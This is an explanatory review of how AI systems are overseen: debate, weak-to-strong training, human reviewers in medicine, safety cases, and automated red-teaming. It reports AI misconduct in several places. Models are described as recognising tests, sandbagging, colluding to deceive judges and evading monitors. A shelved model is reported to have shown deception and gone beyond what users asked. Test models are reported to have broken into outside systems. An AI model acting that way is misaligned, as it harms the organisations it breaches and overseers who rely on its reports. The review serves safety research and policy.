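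In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of questions and compared debate with "consultancy", in which one strong model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judges could not see, but the results were mixed when debaters and judges had the same information.

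Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

When two sides' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker side wins one contest in 11. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third model chose the winner.

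On most sets of questions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points. As the gap widens, the estimated success rate approaches 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

The 51.7% figure already allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and that model then supervises a stronger one still. Using stages narrows the gap between each supervisor and the model it supervises, but every stage has to succeed.

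This result is discouraging for weak judges, but it comes from fitted trends and models that are now old. Engels and colleagues did not train the models to debate or to judge. They also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The finding that better judges help agrees with the earlier experiments and suggests that the judge's ability matters more than the debaters'.

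**Training a strong model on a weak model's labels.** The methods so far help a judge reach a better verdict. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked instead whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a teacher that is often wrong. A weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. Researchers then compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels:

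recovered gap = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. The recovered gap is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the strong model trained on weak labels only matched the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as the strong model trained on correct labels.

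A student can outperform its teacher because it already learned much of the relevant knowledge in earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It can learn to ignore scattered mistakes, but it may copy systematic ones. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, could come close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but only when the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. They recovered much less of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability when training models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, which is much closer to how developers train models to behave well.

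A recovered gap of 0.6 could also mean that accuracy rose from 20% to 56% with a ceiling of 80%, which leaves the model wrong almost half the time. Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so nobody can measure the recovered gap on the tasks where people would need the method most.

### Why better systems need not mean fewer missed errors

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how many errors a system makes and on what share of them the reviewer catches:

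missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught).

An invented example compares an older system with a newer one that makes fewer mistakes, but subtler ones.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Share caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 35 |

The newer system makes 75% fewer errors, but the reviewer misses only 12.5% fewer. If the reviewer caught less than 20% of the newer system's errors, more would be missed than before. A company that gave the newer system twice as much work because it seemed more reliable would miss 70 errors. The remaining errors may also be more serious, since a wrong assumption in a design can do more damage than an obvious arithmetic mistake.

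If a system made 50 errors, an AI critic that raised the share caught from 30% to 60% would cut the number missed from 35 to 20, even if the system did not improve. A company can test whether a critic does this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. This works well for arithmetic or code but is much harder for errors that no one on the staff would recognise, because someone has to write a convincing example.

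## When does a human reviewer still improve the result?

Many rules assume that an AI system is safer when a person checks its work. But a reviewer who can correct the system's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. Let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s.

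A human reviewer improves a system's accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, c is the probability that the reviewer fixes a wrong answer, and s is the probability that the reviewer spoils a right one. If the system is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. A reviewer who improved an older system's results can therefore make a more accurate system's results worse while being just as careful. The formula weights all errors equally, so a reviewer who prevents a few disasters may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls.

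### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored differently, the paper converts every result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the table, a positive number means that people and AI did better together.

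| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Adding a person improved the result when people were better than the AI to begin with, and made it worse when the AI was better. In one study, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

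In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement many oversight rules provide for. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27). Tasks such as writing showed a gain (0.19), but there were too few of them to rule out an effect of zero.

The review, published in a journal in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024), mostly covers AI systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, so the loss might have been fading as AI improved.

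A larger replication with generative AI again found a loss from combining people and AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, and on October 26 they reported 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

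The replication shares hardly any studies with the first review, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and only 54 experiments measured how AI performed alone. Peer review also takes time, so most of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's.

### Radiologists and doctors

Some of the best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist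 read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

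Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for AI being no worse, a ratio below 1.20, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

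The trial is good evidence that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work. It did not measure how much the remaining radiologist adds, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. In the second, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The third tested 70 clinicians with a system designed for collaboration. They were 82% accurate when they went first and 85% accurate when the AI did, which was about as good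 as the AI alone and higher than the 75% with conventional resources.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) used a newer model and harder cases. In the study, 101 US doctors wrote plans for 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. AI help raised their scores, but assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone.

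The doctors often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it. So the doctors knew things the model missed. The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead, because it counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, and a busy doctor may leave routine follow-up unstated.

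The models also made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, usually by leaving out a necessary action. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A reviewer who checks only for wrong statements, and not for missing actions, would miss most of these errors.

The evidence on language models in medicine is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Across two of them, doctors using AI gained an average of 4.9 percentage points, but the predicted range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

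### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People can rely on AI too much or too little, and one experiment measured both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

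| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

In the terms of the formula above, the doctors corrected 34% of CORA's wrong answers and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate was about three times the second, but with a system as accurate as CORA, it had to be more than seven times the second for their review to improve the result.

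Most of the loss came from doctors relying too little on CORA. In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's correct one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study that also found that people discounted correct AI advice.

Overreliance was less common, but it depended strongly on CORA's sources. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small. Citations also made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, so removing them would not solve the problem.

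Reviewers are more likely to over-rely on an AI system when they lack time. Suppose a reviewer has 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can do only 30. Information matters as much as time. A loan officer who sees an applicant's risk score but not the applicant's records has no grounds for disagreeing with the score. Staff who approve targets suggested by military AI systems face the same constraints.

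### Does routine use of AI weaken skill?

Someone who rarely works without AI may become worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues and reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

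The fall may have other causes. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per patient did not change significantly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a study at one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023, found no evidence of lost skill.

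Even if doctors do lose skill, their patients could still get better care while the AI is available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. The loss of skill would matter when the AI fails or when a hospital counts on the doctor as an independent check.

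### Work designs that help

A human reviewer can still improve the result by deciding only the cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI system is 98% accurate on 800 cases where it is confident and 70% accurate on 200 where it is not, which makes it 92.4% accurate overall. If a person who is right 85% of the time decides the 200 uncertain cases, overall accuracy rises to 95.4%. If the same person decided every case, it would be 85%. This division of cases doesn't help if the cases that are hard for the AI are just as hard for the person, or if the AI is confident when it is wrong.

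MASAI used a related method, assigning more radiologists to the riskiest scans. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work. However, it compared separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review included only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance.

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer provides an independent opinion. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of cases and are both wrong on 2%. If a senior doctor settled the disagreements, the result would be better than the AI alone as long as the senior doctor was right in more than 69% of them, which is the AI's own accuracy on those cases. If the first doctor tended to copy the AI, many of these useful disagreements would disappear.

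The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that supports combining separate opinions. Groups that included both people and AI systems outperformed groups of only one kind because people and AI systems made different errors. But people can still defer to an AI system after making their own judgment, as happened in the CORA experiment, where all the doctors answered first. In the trial of 70 clinicians, it made little difference whether they gave their judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer.

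**Adding another AI reviewer.** Wu and colleagues also had AI models review each other's medical plans. This helped only when a strong model did the final review, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work. As with people, a reviewer helps most when it is capable and makes different mistakes from the one whose work it reviews. The scalable oversight methods described earlier aim to give human judges the same kind of help.

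### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote identification from biometric data such as faces, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

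These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on July 27. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into products from August 2, 2028.

Article 14 rightly warns about over-reliance but does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. It also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A company could train its staff, give them a button to reject decisions, and never find out whether using it improved the decisions.

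Critics object that oversight duties can shift blame from the people who built or bought a bad system to someone with little power over it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make faulty systems look legitimate, because people often cannot do the checking the rules require. Medicine already has this problem, as Wu and colleagues note that developers expect doctors to take responsibility for every output, although models cannot reliably signal uncertainty.

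Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly answers the objection by requiring that overseers have authority. But a reviewer with 90 seconds per case has little real power, even with formal authority. Regulators could check this by asking how often reviewers overrule the system, how often those overrulings are correct, and whether anyone penalises reviewers for slowing the work.

### Accountability and values

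Human reviewers contribute more than accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want a person who can explain the decision, hear an objection and change the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may need to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because an AI system does not share human values. In those cases it makes sense to compare the person's work with and without AI, and on average AI improves it.

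The argument for human review is strong when the decision depends on values. For example, one patient may accept severe side effects from a treatment to live longer, while another would not. A model can predict the side effects, but the patient should make the choice with a doctor's help.

The argument is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. If a reviewer makes the reading less accurate, keeping one for the sake of accountability harms patients. A reviewer who only signs the system's output doesn't improve accuracy and adds little accountability. The hospital could instead be accountable for choosing the system, measuring its errors and handling complaints, without a doctor approving every result.

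### Evaluating the team

Most AI tests score the system alone, so they cannot show whether a reviewer helps. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose that developers also test people and AI as a team. They argue that testing AI against people steers companies towards replacing workers and neglects abilities such as asking useful questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite earlier research in which a more accurate AI system could make the team perform worse, because people found its mistakes harder to predict.

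Evaluations of human-AI teams would measure how well the team does the task, how the work affects the people (including their learning and whether they trust the AI appropriately), and how smoothly the people and the AI work together. Tests of the AI alone would remain as a first screen because they take few resources. Tests with simulated users would come next, and real participants would test systems close to release.

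The suggested first trial would use real software problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It would compare four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems each solves, how long it takes, and whether people are right when they accept or overrule the AI. Participants would also solve problems without AI before and after the session.

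This design would fill two gaps in the medical evidence. The AI-alone condition, which MASAI lacked, would show what the human reviewer adds. The tests before and after could detect a loss of skill, although a single session is too short to show the effect of months of routine use.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because participants differ in how well they use AI. Shared testing platforms or simulated users could lower the cost, but simulated users probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue, which are among the main reasons reviewers miss errors.

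## How should oversight change as systems approach and pass human level?

No single way of overseeing AI suits every level of ability, because a reviewer who improves a mediocre system's work can make an excellent system's work worse. As a system improves, its developer needs different evidence that it is safe to use, and fewer people can judge that evidence. Much of the published work on this problem concerns *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some countries already require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

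### What a safety case argues

*Safety Cases* (2024) compares the main arguments that an AI system is safe to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant incapable of theft (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security service may say that the diamond is secure (deference).

Developers can argue that an AI system will not cause a particular harm on four grounds: inability, meaning it could not cause the harm even without restrictions; control, meaning restrictions such as monitoring and isolation would stop it; trustworthiness, meaning it would not cause the harm even if it could; and deference, meaning a credible AI adviser judges it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to begin with inability, because the methods for showing it were relatively well established. Nobody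 had yet stress-tested the other arguments in the real world, and developers would need them just when systems had become more dangerous.

Inability is the easiest argument to support because a model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the full dangerous ability. The argument can still fail if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately did badly.

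Control is harder to show because the safeguards have to stop methods that nobody has tried yet. Developers hire "red teams" to play the attacker, and if a red team fails, they infer that a real attacker would fail too. That inference is sound only if the red team is at least as skilled as the attacker. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this becomes hard to claim once a system is about as capable as human experts.

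Trustworthiness is harder still, because it concerns how a system will behave in every situation, including those where it could get away with causing harm. Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 3,000 tests. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper limit on its rate of sabotage is about 3 divided by 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the company then gives the model a million tasks, the test results are consistent with up to about 1,000 acts of sabotage. This estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

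That assumption is doubtful because models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Current models may well do better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

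If a model can recognise tests, its test results can hide a serious problem. If it misbehaved in 2% of real tasks, 1,000 realistic tests would reveal about 20 cases. But if it recognised 95% of the tests and behaved well in those, the same tests would reveal only about one case, which a team might dismiss as a glitch. Developers can reduce this risk by building tests from records of real work, monitoring actual use, and studying the model's internal computations.

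A deference argument doesn't avoid these difficulties, since the developer first has to show that the AI adviser is trustworthy.

In practice, developers combine several kinds of safety argument. The core argument of Anthropic's August report on risks from misaligned models has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and several claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

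Combining arguments helps less if they can fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of both is 0.4%. But a model able to hide its misalignment from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If that raises the chance of failure to 60%, the combined risk triples to 1.2%.

### Four stages in one domain

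The stages below combine arguments from *Safety Cases*, *Safety cases for frontier AI* and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* with responses to doubt that draw on what Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

| Stage | Evidence that can justify use | Who can judge it | When to test | Under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below experts | Failure on tests easier than the harmful task, despite strong elicitation | Most practitioners | Often enough to leave time to build safeguards | Improve the elicitation and test again |
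| Close to experts | Safeguards that withstand skilled testers | Experienced specialists, including outsiders | At every new model and major change in tools | Assume the model has the ability and apply the safeguards |
| Past most experts | Safeguards that withstand human and AI testers, plus a record of good behaviour | The few best specialists, with AI tools and inside access | Before any internal use, with monitoring afterwards | Restrict access or pause |
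| Past all experts | Independent checks of the work, plus strong evidence of trustworthiness | Nobody can judge all the work directly, but people can judge the checks and the training records | Before any internal use, with constant monitoring afterwards | Allow only checkable or reversible work |

While a system is clearly below experts, the developer can work out how often to test it:

longest interval = (margin ÷ monthly gain) − months needed to build safeguards.

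Suppose a model scores 12 points below experts, new models gain 1.5 points a month, and safeguards take five months to build. Models would match experts in eight months, so the interval is 8 − 5, or three months. If the result is zero or less, the developer must start building safeguards before any test shows a need. Developers should measure the margin from the skill level the harm requires, which may be far below that of the best specialists if the concern is that models could help novices.

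Once a model is close to experts, test results are usually ambiguous, and the developer's response to doubt matters most. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so for Astra, when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. The two companies don't always agree on how much caution is enough. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

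Once a system outperforms most experts, few people can still find errors in its work. Five specialists who each check four outputs a day can review 100 in a working week, while the system may produce thousands. They are most useful for checking random samples and the decisions that would do the most damage if wrong.

Once a system outperforms every human in a domain, people can still use a proof checker, wait for the outcome of a reversible decision, or test for known weaknesses, as amateurs can with Go programs. None of these methods works for a plan that has to succeed on the first try. A developer with doubts about such a system should limit what the system is allowed to do, because having more people read the plan would add little.

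### AI systems as safety testers

Human red teams may already be too weak for some control arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal for automated testing to outperform the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that future attackers might be more sophisticated than the people it could pay to imitate them.

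On October 19, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. From April to September, the company had run bounties against its biological weapons classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. It compared its automated system with those bounties on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The AI system matched the best human submission in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

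In November, Anthropic published more details and called the system Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that human testers in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity way around the safeguards for only one of the eight questions, and less severe ones for three more. In a separate test of whether models leak their hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

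The lead is large, but Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the results. The 24 pairs also reuse the same eight questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 unrelated tests. And Anvil is based on Claude, so it may overlook the same things as other Claude models.

Better testers are more likely to find flaws in the safeguards, which also makes it harder to claim that none remain. If Anvil finds a way through in two days, the control argument fails until someone fixes the flaw. If Anvil finds nothing, the developer has evidence that an attacker of about Anvil's skill would also fail, which is stronger than any claim based on the human testers. But the next model may be a better attacker than Anvil, so developers would need to upgrade their testers as often as their models.

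### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

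These are failures of trustworthiness rather than signs of a new dangerous ability. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cyber attack, but a model with similar abilities and worse conduct did not pass. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release, at least when the model fails them visibly.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the final version may have become more honest or may only have become better at this set of tests. Tests that the developer did not use during training can help distinguish the two. A model that behaves better can also be harder to oversee. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised task, but Astra's written reasoning, which monitors read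 for signs of trouble, is harder to monitor.

### Oversight before release

Many safeguards apply when a company releases a model to the public. By then, staff may have used it inside the company for months, which is called *internal deployment*. During that time, the model may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models. It may also help build its successor, and could pass on a hidden fault before the first model is released.

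Testing AI systems can cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that they had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Neither Hugging Face nor the three organisations Claude accessed had agreed to the risk as customers.

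Both companies now review models before internal use. OpenAI has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and its monitoring of Astra includes the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until stricter security requirements were in place on August 28. Anthropic's August report claims that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by outsiders, which is a strong reason to start oversight before release. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Monitoring is still imperfect, and METR (2026) found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems during a three-week test.

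Outsiders who can use only the public version of a model cannot check most of this. Arguments that a system is trustworthy depend on training records, internal incidents and what staff have noticed, so evaluators need access much like an employee's. METR had such access for its study of research speed at Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The rules provide for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

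Evaluating from inside a company is a major improvement on testing from outside, but the company can still decide whom to invite and what they may publish. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that much of the best evidence can be redacted. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support deeper access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. Public funding and a legal right of access would make it less risky for evaluators to report unfavourable findings.

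### One system at two stages

How GPT-6.2 Astra compares with humans varies by domain. It is probably better than most specialists at cyberattacks, since it solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs. It has not clearly passed all of them, because its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. When Hong tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, which includes drafting research articles, it did not meet the standard for employees.

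An editor at Epoch AI can oversee an AI system's articles in the ordinary way, by reading the drafts and checking the figures, because the editor knows more than the system about what makes a good article and can easily discard a bad draft. Oversight of cyber work has to rely on tests by specialists and other AI systems, limits on access, and monitoring.

These two kinds of oversight cannot be completely separate, because the system can use any of its abilities on any task. If the editor asks for a chart and the data are on a server the system has no permission to open, a weak writer that is also a strong hacker could break in to get them. The editor can judge the article because its quality depends on the system's writing skill, but the system's permissions should depend on the most dangerous thing it could do with them, even when the task is harmless.

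### Slow down, adapt, or let AI oversee AI?

**Slowing or stopping at set points.** Supporters of this approach think capabilities are improving faster than anyone can gather evidence that they are safe to use. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Some developers now support milder limits. In November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence to keep humans in control of the future, which it also gives as a reason to keep building AI. Because automated research could outrun governance and safety measures, Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the pace of development by mid-January 2027, or explain why it has decided not to.

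A limit works only if it covers every developer that could reach it, and governments have no proven way to verify that. Supporters can reply that even a one-year delay would give researchers time to develop arguments that a system is trustworthy, which are far from ready. The value of such a delay is a good reason to build ways to verify a limit now, before there is agreement on when to stop.

**Reforming institutions and making society resilient.** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will determine how fast. They criticise both AI company leaders who treat superintelligence as all-powerful and critics who rely mainly on slowing capabilities. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think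 society needs defences that work even when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences.

They also doubt that AI is close to automating open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, to get early warning if they are wrong.

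Relying on resilience is risky because organisations may take years to change, while attackers can adopt new models much faster, and an engineered pandemic may allow no time to recover. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligence would bring much greater changes than comparisons with earlier technologies suggest. Still, faster software updates and better disease surveillance would help whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and neither requires agreement between rival developers.

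If only AI can keep up with AI, it may have to do most of the testing, monitoring and safety research. Anvil is one example, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes another, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%.

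The agents could improve their methods through repeated trials, which favours them over a person with one day. The more important limit is that a benchmark decided whether each fix worked. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people will miss their errors. Deciding whether a superhuman model is trustworthy is hard to supervise because an AI overseer might share the model's blind spots, or even cooperate with it, and people would have no independent way to tell. AI overseers are therefore easiest to justify where people can check their reports, such as when Anvil finds a jailbreak that a person can try.
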